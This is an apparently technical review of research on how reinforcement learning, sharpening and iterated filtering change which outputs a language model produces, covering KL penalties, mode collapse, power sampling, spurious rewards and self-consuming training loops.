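With a KL penalty, any response that has some probability in the base model keeps some at the optimum, because every weight exp(R/β) is positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the penalty "prevents mode collapse", meaning the loss of all but a few kinds of output. This is a very weak guarantee of variety. At β = 0.05, all responses other than B together keep about 0.002% of the probability, which a user would call a collapse.

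GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual objective often has an optimum with little variety, so better optimization wouldn't help. At that optimum, small differences in reward put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring responses, and responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model. They propose giving each response above a quality threshold a reward bonus that exactly offsets its lower base probability, which makes all such responses equally likely at the optimum.

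*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. It argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward collapse, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. Both remedies are still reweightings if the base model gives every good response some probability. But they largely remove the base model's influence over which good responses become common, so pretraining explains less of the final mix.

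### What training reaches

A real training run adjusts a network from a limited number of samples and may end up far from Q*. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if they were in the right format. At the optimum, the two answers would keep the ratio they had in the base model. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training.

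The collapse went further than the optimum required. This may be because each batch of samples contains more of one answer by chance, and when the rewards are equal, only a weak KL penalty restores the balance. With the adjusted rewards, many runs learned to give the two answers about equally often, so the model could evidently keep producing both when the objective favored this strongly enough.

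In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety more to the training process than to the optimum it aims for. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, with the correct answers in their original proportions. They regard this as an ideal target. But KL-penalized training minimizes the model's divergence from the target averaged over the model's own samples, so correct answers that the model has stopped producing have little effect. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this familiar argument that a flexible enough model can match a varied target under either direction of KL divergence. However, their own experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that training can leave a model far from a target it is able to match.

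Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues cite several from 2025, including one from Mistral AI, that set β to zero. With a reward of 0 or 1, even a tiny penalty gives the objective a single optimum, close to the base model conditioned on success. Without the penalty, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, whether it keeps the base model's proportions or gives the same answer every time. The outcome then depends on the starting point, the samples and the details of the algorithm.

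Ending a run early can partly replace the penalty. In an idealized version of training, each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηR), where η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps the weight is exp(ηtR), the same as in the penalized optimum with β = 1/(ηt). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealized training. If a run brought B to 69%, a run twice as long would bring it above 99.99%. Real runs don't follow this path closely, especially at the start, when a batch of 512 responses has only a 5% chance of including B.

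In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied real training in models they had pretrained themselves, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what text each had seen. The text included general mathematical material and up to three sets of worked problems, each in a distinctive format. TinyGSM's solutions were Python functions that all had the same name, OpenMathInstruct1's put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2's were in ordinary language. Because the formats were distinct, the researchers could count how often a model used each one.

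They then trained the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. They normally set the KL coefficient to 0.001, but also tried 0 and 0.01.

One of the smaller models began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the training problems, it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, from four passes through that data to eight. The new model started with similar shares, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and accuracy fell.

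With a small β, each format's share of the answers to a given question should, at the optimum, be proportional to its base share times its accuracy. If the base shares were 28% for TinyGSM and 62% for the other format, TinyGSM solutions would have to be correct about 42 times as often as the others to reach 95%. Wherever both formats sometimes gave correct answers, the optimum would normally keep a noticeable share of each. Yet one format took over almost completely, and a different format won when the starting shares were similar. These results suggest that the course of training mattered as well as the objective.

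The penalty was also far too small to prevent the change. Moving every response into a format that already has a 28% share requires a KL divergence of only 1.27 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, this reduces the reward by about 0.0013, equivalent to roughly an eighth of a percentage point of accuracy. Even at 0.01, the reduction is equivalent to little more than one point. It is therefore unsurprising that Zhao and colleagues got much the same results without the penalty as with the normal setting.

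With the higher KL coefficient, TinyGSM still became the most common format in a model pretrained on all three, but some ordinary-language solutions remained. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with the weaker penalty, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts held steady instead of declining slightly.

Model size also affected which format won. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three formats moved to ordinary language, although at the start that was its least common format and TinyGSM was its most accurate. So neither the most common format nor the most accurate one is certain to win. However, these are small models on one kind of task, and the winning formats weren't rare to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show a one-in-ten-thousand behavior taking over.

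The training method mattered too. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, sampling 64 solutions per problem and fine-tuning on the correct ones. They repeated this for up to three rounds, drawing new samples from the latest model but always restarting the fine-tuning from the original base model. The models moved only mildly toward one format and were less accurate than those trained with PPO. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the restarts held the models back.

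## Sharpening: using the model's own probabilities as the weight

A filter or a reward normally relies on a judgment from outside the model, such as a correct answer or a human preference. A developer can instead use the model's own probabilities as the weights, which shifts the model toward the responses it already makes most probable. Researchers call this sharpening, and some suspect that it is much of what reinforcement learning does to a language model.

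### Self-reward

Several groups had improved language models by training them on their own responses, without outside feedback. This was puzzling because, by the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a model's output cannot create information that the model lacked. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) developed a theory of sharpening to explain these improvements.

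The proposed explanation is that self-improvement saves computation. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be extremely hard. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently. Sharpening does this search during training, so the finished model can give the response straight away.

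A self-reward is any score for a response that comes from the model alone, such as the grade it gives when prompted to act as a judge, or the share of its samples that reach the same final answer. Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the response's probability, ln P(y). Maximizing it means moving all the probability onto the most likely response to each prompt, which they call maximum-likelihood sharpening. In practice, it is enough to raise that response's probability above one half, because greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, is then certain to produce it.

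They analyze two ways of training a model toward this goal. SFT-Sharpening, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, is rejection sampling with the self-reward as the score. For each prompt, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one that is most probable under the starting model, then fine-tunes on the kept responses.

RLHF-Sharpening instead uses ln P(y) as the reward in the KL-penalized objective. The exponential weights then become powers of the probability:

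P(y) × exp(ln P(y) ÷ β) = P(y)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, the optimum squares each of the base model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1. To train toward this optimum, Huang and colleagues sample two responses to each prompt and adjust the model until β times the difference between the responses' log ratios matches the difference between their self-rewards.

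### Coverage

Both algorithms can only learn from responses that turn up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this limit with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 ÷ P(most likely response)

For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed to see the most likely response once, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average across prompts. If the most likely response had a probability of 1 in 100 on half of the prompts and 1 in a million on the other half, C would be about 500,000.

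They prove a lower bound for methods that only sample responses and look up their probabilities. Suppose that such a method must work for every model in some family and may fail on a fraction ε of prompts. For the hardest families, the total number of samples has to be at least of the order of

C × ln(number of models in the family) ÷ (ε² × (1 + ln(C/ε)))

SFT-Sharpening comes close to this bound if N, the number of samples per prompt, is on the order of C/ε and the network can represent the best-of-N distribution. In a version that draws more samples for harder prompts, the total number of samples needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

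C can be enormous for long answers because even the most likely exact wording may be very improbable. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results for a looser goal, where any response with nearly the highest log-probability counts as a success. This goal requires much less coverage.

Exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d known features. An algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar responses can work out the weights and so identify the best response without having to sample it by chance. The number of samples then grows polynomially with d, whereas C can grow exponentially. The proof assumes that the best response is more probable than the runner-up by at least a fixed ratio, and that the algorithm can look up the probability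 of any response. Huang and colleagues call the example stylized, since anyone who already knew the weights could write down the sharpened model directly. They did not test exploration in their experiments.

### Best-of-50 experiments

The theory shows how to make likely responses common, but not that they are good. Huang and colleagues tested whether they are, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and kept the one with the highest probability. Most of the models had already been through post-training, so the results are more about sharpening in general than about pretraining.

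This beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were more mixed, though performance improved for every model on at least one task and on every task with at least one model. Most of the gain usually came within the first 10 or 20 samples. In the combinations examined, correct responses also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

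More samples sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, selection favored short responses that left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by response length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains.

For almost every question, at least one of the 50 samples was correct, which suggests that a better self-reward could improve accuracy further. But some of the tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

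Huang and colleagues then ran SFT-Sharpening on four of the more promising combinations. In relative terms, the best checkpoint of Phi-3.5-Mini was 19% more accurate than greedy decoding on competition mathematics, 12% more accurate on logic questions, and less than 2% more accurate on grade-school problems. Mistral 7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. So fine-tuning can provide at least some of the benefit of drawing 50 samples.

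### The power distribution

A developer who wants to favor likely responses without always choosing the most likely one can raise every response's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescale. The result, called the power distribution, is also the optimum of RLHF-Sharpening when α = 1 + 1/β.

People often confuse the power distribution with lowering the temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at every step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two are different. To weight a next token, lowering the temperature adds up the probabilities of every response that could follow from it and then raises the total to the power, whereas the power distribution raises each complete response's probability to the power before adding.

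Suppose 40% of a model's responses begin with "First" and all continue in the same way. The other 60% begin with "Well" and divide equally among three continuations, so each of those full responses has a probability of 20%. If α is 2, the power distribution gives "First" a weight of 0.16 and "Well" a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so 57% of responses now begin with "First". Squaring the token probabilities instead gives "First" a weight of 0.16 and "Well" a weight of 0.36, so only 31% begin with "First". The power distribution favors an opening that leads to one likely response over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

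Sharpening can help with reasoning, where a likely first step may lead only to many different answers that are each unlikely. Whether sharpening makes a rare behavior more or less common depends on how many different responses show that behavior.

### One response against many

Suppose one response has a probability of 1%, and a million others share the remaining 99% equally. Squaring gives the single response a weight of 0.0001. Each of the others starts at 0.00000099, and their squares add up to only about 0.00000098. After rescaling, the single response has risen from 1% to about 99% of the probability, even though no judge preferred it.

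If a million differently worded responses share that 1% equally instead, and everything else stays the same, their squared probabilities add up to only 0.0000000001, and the behavior falls from 1% of responses to about 0.01%. The behavior started with the same probability in both cases, so a reward of 1 for the behavior and 0 for everything else would have made it equally common in both.

If m equally likely responses show the behavior and n equally likely responses don't, the rule is

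new odds = (old odds)^α × (n ÷ m)^(α − 1)

Suppose a behavior starts at 1%, and a million alternatives split the remaining probability evenly. Squaring raises the behavior to one half if its 1% is divided evenly among about 102 responses, and to less if it is divided among more. Behavior B, which starts at one in ten thousand, could also become the most likely behavior. If B were a single response against the same million alternatives, squaring would raise it from 0.01% to about 1%, and a fourth power would raise it to 99%.

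Sharpening tends to promote stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, over behaviors that can be worded in a vast number of ways, whether good, like a careful proof, or bad, like a subtle lie. Counting final answers instead of exact responses avoids some of this, because all the ways of reaching an answer count together. That may be part of why majority voting did better in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

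### Power sampling

No program can calculate the power distribution exactly for long responses, because rescaling would require adding up the powered probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then compares the old and new versions by their probabilities raised to the fourth power, correcting for how likely it was to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if it scores higher and sometimes accepts it if it scores lower. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next block.

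They compared this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. They used GRPO to train on mathematics problems with correct answers, whereas power sampling involved no training. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, were:

| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
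|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling performed nearly as well as GRPO without using any correct answers, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, produced most of the same gain on MATH-500. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO was on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% and GRPO scored 13.4%. That gap is partly due to the GRPO run damaging the model, which had scored 21.3% before training.

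Karan and Du also found that the GRPO model's responses were concentrated among those with the highest probability under the base model, more so than power sampling's responses. This would happen if reinforcement learning mainly sharpens, but also if training selected correct responses, since these already tend to have higher probabilities under the base model.

Later work has made power sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few clusters of positions where the next token is uncertain, so it concentrates revisions there.

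The gains do not extend to every harder task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a test of power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favors high-probability text can easily get stuck in it.

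### Sharpening against task rewards

Power sampling uses extra computation on each answer, while GRPO changes the network, so comparing them mixes a difference in method with a difference in aim. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) removed the difference in method by using the same reinforcement learning procedure for both aims. In one set of runs, the reward was 1 for a correct answer. In another, it was the log-probability of the response under the starting model. The paper used three small post-trained models, and also tested power sampling and beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel.

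| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 65.8% | 46.3% | 27.6% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% |
| Sharpening by training, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| Sharpening by training, final checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Task reward, final checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% |

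Sharpening helped at first, but then accuracy collapsed in all three models. The optimizer was working properly, since the log-probability it was meant to increase kept rising. The collapse happened because training increased log-probability by shortening the responses. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so shorter responses usually have higher probabilities.

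This effect can be large. A 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a total probability of about 1 in 10^23. A five-token non-answer that the model gives one time in a million is nearly 10^17 times as likely as that particular solution. Full sharpening could therefore make the non-answer the standard response, even if every token in the model's good answers had a fairly high probability.

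Mittal and colleagues tested whether response length caused the collapse by holding it constant. During training, they made the model keep writing past the marker that normally ends a response until it reached the token limit, and counted the probability of the whole text. In testing, responses ended at the marker as usual. The final Qwen2.5-3B model then scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%. This removed the collapse, but both models still scored well below the ones trained with a task reward.

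They conclude that sharpening during sampling works partly because it uses too little computation to reach its own optimum. This would explain why Karan and Du saw no such collapse. With ten revisions per block, their sampled responses averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600.

Milder sharpening is safer. Mittal and colleagues also trained models toward the power distribution with no task reward. The final Qwen2.5-3B model scored 19.8% on Math-500 with α at 4 and 61.7% with α at 1.25. The non-answer example suggests why. If all the model's other responses were equally likely 500-token solutions, squaring the probabilities would make the model give the non-answer almost every time, while a power of 1.25 would increase the non-answer's probability to only about 1.6%.

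At this milder setting, Qwen3-4B also rose from 9.4% to 15.3% on another difficult contest, HMMT 2025, close to the 16.6% it reached with a task reward. So light sharpening can sometimes do much of what a task reward does, at least with small models on mathematics. But the task reward was more reliable, and its lead on AIME 2024 was larger. Adding it with a weak KL penalty even prevented the collapse, bringing Qwen2.5-3B from 19.8% to 65.6% with α still at 4.

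Some training methods sharpen the model's distribution even though they use correct answers. In one form of self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a correct response that the model produced earlier, and training pulls the model's token probabilities toward the copy's. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that this can widen the gap in probability between common and rare correct responses. The response shown to the copy usually follows a common approach, so the copy favors that approach. In their toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation always collapsed onto the region that the starting distribution slightly favored, however strong the KL penalty, while GRPO with any KL penalty kept both.

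### Random rewards

A reward that doesn't depend on the response should leave the optimum unchanged, because every response receives the same reward on average. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards decided by a coin toss raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any response that put an answer in the required box raised it by 13.8.

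They traced part of the improvement to what they call code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem by writing Python code that it could not run. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% after training on spurious rewards. Before training, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without code.

This shift can't easily account for the whole gain. If each style had kept its original accuracy, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The other 10 or so points would have to come from better answers within each style, or from problems where switching to code helped unusually much. Code reasoning was already the model's usual behavior from the start, and raising its share from 65% to 90% requires only about 0.17 nats of KL divergence.

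Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping. GRPO stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, in one update. A token with a probability of 80% can therefore rise to 96%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Over many updates, this could favor whatever the model already did most.

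Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. They found that clipping makes the model's output less varied under random rewards, but answers didn't reliably improve as variety fell.

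The effect also depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The useful habit differed even within the Qwen family. Reinforcement learning brought out code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 improved mainly by moving away from code and toward reasoning in ordinary language.

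Another possibility is that the Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that their pretraining data included problems from popular benchmarks, so training might only have made memorized answers easier to recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

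Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards also improved a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But they acknowledge that the Llama base model and the stronger model both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result mainly shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

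They suggest that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. But by their own formula, random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average. This may explain why strong models are more stable under such training, but not why they improve.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and still rewarded responses at random. For OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem. Its explanation is that the instruction alone can bring out useful mathematical behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

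## What repeated rounds of filtering add

A filter that triples the odds of a one-in-ten-thousand behavior raises it to only three in ten thousand. But a developer can fine-tune a model on the filtered responses, sample from the new model, and filter again. Many methods that train language models on their own output use this process, called iterated filtering.

### From STaR to theorem provers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such a loop to teach reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of problems with known answers. They kept the responses that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the new model try the problems again. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds.

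In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and fine-tuned the base model on the correct ones, using at most 10 per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Both methods resemble expert iteration, which dates from 2017. Expert iteration originally used a search procedure to find better responses than the model would give on its own, then trained the model to imitate them.

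The largest PaLM 2 model solved 41% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. When Singh and colleagues instead ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, it solved 40.3%. Extra rounds therefore helped slightly more than extra samples, though Singh and colleagues note that results may vary between fine-tuning runs. On programming problems, the second round lowered the model's test accuracy while its training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only about 2,300 training problems.

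### Weights to the power k

Suppose a developer has unlimited samples, and each new model matches the filtered distribution exactly. The first round multiplies each response's probability by its weight w(y) and rescales. The second round does the same to the result, so after k rounds

new probability = P(y) × w(y)^k ÷ Z

where Z again makes the total one. If every response in B has weight u and every other response has weight v, the odds of B grow by a factor of (u ÷ v)^k.

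Take a filter that passes each B response with probability 90% and each other response with probability 30%. It triples the odds of B in every round:

| Rounds | Odds multiplied by | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 18% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 66% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 98% |

A developer who checked the model after five rounds would find B in about one response in 40, but after nine rounds would find it in most responses. If the filter changed between rounds, the final weight would be the product of the weights from each round.

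An exact filter, which keeps every B response and discards everything else, is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Its weights are all 1 or 0, and these numbers stay the same when raised to any power. After the first round, every response is B, so later rounds have nothing to discard.

The same is true of an inaccurate filter that always makes the same mistakes. The table is for a filter that makes a fresh decision each time it is given a response, as an inconsistent human judge might. A fixed computer program could also pass 90% of B responses and 30% of the others, but it would pass the same ones every time. Every weight would then be 1 or 0, and B would stay at 0.03% however many rounds the developer ran.

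Real training can fall between these two cases, because a model may learn habits as well as individual responses. If each question has five possible answers, guessing succeeds on about 20% of new questions. If sound reasoning succeeds on 90%, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever habit produced the correct answers, each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning over guessing by about 4.5. If the model just memorizes its lucky guesses, they pass every later check on the same questions, so sound reasoning gains no further advantage after the first round.

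When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied responses, more of the responses reached correct answers through bad reasoning. In arithmetic, these lucky successes made the written steps meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

### Finite samples

A developer could get the ideal result of nine rounds in one by keeping only responses that pass nine independent checks. About 39% of B responses would pass all nine, compared with 0.002% of the others, so B would again make up 66% of what was left. But the developer would need about 17,000 samples for every response kept, or 17 million to collect 1,000. Nine rounds that each kept 1,000 responses would need only about 27,000 samples in total, since each new model is already more likely to produce B.

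This saving depends on B turning up early. If the developer draws 1,000 samples in each round, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 shows B, which would leave the filter with no examples of B to pass on.

If each new model copied the frequencies in its training set exactly, B would usually disappear for good. But if a single B response got through the first filter, it would be one of about 300, or 0.33%. The next 1,000 samples would then contain about three B responses, and B's share would probably keep growing. Overall, B would take over in about 8% of such runs and vanish in the rest, even though the model and the filter were the same in all of them. Increasing the first round to 50,000 samples would reduce the chance of losing B in that round to about 1%.

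In practice, fine-tuning usually doesn't eliminate responses completely, because the network keeps some probability on those missing from its latest training set. Restarting from the base model in every round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, also brings back some responses that an earlier round may have lost.

### Rising thresholds

If responses can be partly right, a developer can begin with a lenient filter and make it stricter. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events, works this way. A program draws samples, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, fits a new distribution to those, and draws again from it. The score needed to stay in the top tenth rises from round to round.

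Suppose B is the top-scoring 0.01% of the base model's responses. If the model fits the filtered responses perfectly after each round, the first round keeps the top 10% of the base distribution, the second the top 1%, the third the top 0.1%, and the fourth the top 0.01%, which is B. With 1,000 samples per round, a developer would have about 100 responses in B after 4,000 samples. Filtering the base model's output directly would take about a million samples to find as many.

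The final distribution is the base model conditioned on B, with or without rising thresholds. Rising thresholds only make it easier to reach, and they require a score that distinguishes better failures from worse ones, such as the number of correct steps in a proof. Singh and colleagues adapted ReST, which raised its reward threshold over successive rounds of fine-tuning. They dropped the rising threshold because their rewards were all 0 or 1, and every threshold between those values keeps the same responses.

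### Problems solved in later rounds

Even with an exact filter and no partial credit, later rounds can help if training on solved problems makes the model better at others. The new model may then solve some problems that the old one always failed, and these solutions go into the next training set.

STaR's arithmetic experiments show this. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and longer ones almost never. Over the rounds, it generally did poorly at each length until it had become good at numbers one digit shorter, so the easier sums acted like a lower threshold.

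The loop stops when a round solves no new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. With these hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose to 32% after one round, and the model could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. The hints let the developer train on responses the model would rarely have produced from the original prompt, which filtering ordinary samples can't do.

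Mathematical theorem proving is a good test of later rounds because the proof-checking language Lean can verify every proof. In each round, *Goedel-Prover* (2025) generated 16 candidate proofs for each statement, kept one that Lean accepted, if any, and retrained its base model on all the proofs found so far. By the algebra, rounds after the first should add little for a single statement that the model can already prove. But *BFS-Prover* (2025) reports that its system reached harder theorems over the rounds, and its proofs tended to get longer.

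How long the gains last seems to vary. *OptProver* (2026) reports the largest improvement in the first round of expert iteration and smaller ones in each later round, which it attributes to the difficulty of the remaining problems. *OProver* (2026) reports that later rounds kept producing stronger provers. However, its system also stored the verified proofs in a memory that the model could consult, so filtering and fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

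### Selection by users

People can run a similar loop unintentionally. The image generator Midjourney typically shows a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and a later model may train on them.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modeled this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user picks an output with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is an unobserved reward that measures how much people like the output. If the user chooses from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so t rounds produce the distribution that maximizes the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/t.

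If B has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, B makes up half of all outputs after a little over nine rounds, the same share it reached at β = 0.109. With a reward of only 0.1, B would take about 92 rounds to reach that share, but it would still eventually make up most outputs. This shift can happen without anyone computing a reward or intending to optimize anything.

The process is slower when users choose from fewer candidates. If a user picks from K candidates, no output can become more than K times as likely in one round, the same limit as for best-of-n. With four candidates and a reward of 1, B would take about 14 rounds to reach half.

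Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round until all outputs have the same reward. If the starting model gave the highest-reward outputs nonzero probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs, which keep their original relative probabilities. In theory, then, even unlimited rounds only select among outputs the starting model could produce.

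They also tested the loop on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500, and retrained the model. When the reward favored airplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the category. The mix of categories still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

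Mixing in original data can limit this growth. Suppose one-sixth of each round's training data consists of outputs that users chose from four candidates, and the rest comes from the base model. The proof by Ferbach and colleagues implies that no output can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was at the start, so B stays below 0.025%. This guarantee requires the curated share to be less than one divided by the number of candidates, which is 25% here. If half the data were curated and users always picked B when they saw it, B would level off at about 46%.

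The theory assumes that users' preferences stay fixed and that nobody tampers with their choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data was not an adequate defense when an attacker corrupts the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change in response to the model's output. The weights then depend on earlier rounds, so the loop can settle on an outcome that one would not predict from the original preferences.

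### Noisy verifiers

Automatic checks on code are often unreliable, since a test suite can miss errors or reject a valid solution. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such mistakes only slow down training or can make it go the wrong way. They analyzed GRPO and defined J as the share of correct responses that pass the check minus the share of incorrect responses that pass.

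When J is positive, the model improves, and more noise mainly slows the improvement. When J is zero, the reward has no consistent effect. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python using deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Iterated filtering also changes direction where the two pass rates are equal, but its speed depends on their ratio. Pass rates of 9% and 3% triple the odds of B, just as rates of 90% and 30% do. In Rad and colleagues' equations, however, learning would start about 3.7 times more slowly with the lower pass rates.

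Rarity also slows learning more under their equations than under ideal filtering. When the verifier sometimes accepts wrong responses, GRPO takes roughly ten times as long to make a correct response common if that response starts out ten times rarer. Ideal filtering that triples the response's odds each round needs only about two more rounds, provided there are enough samples to include it.

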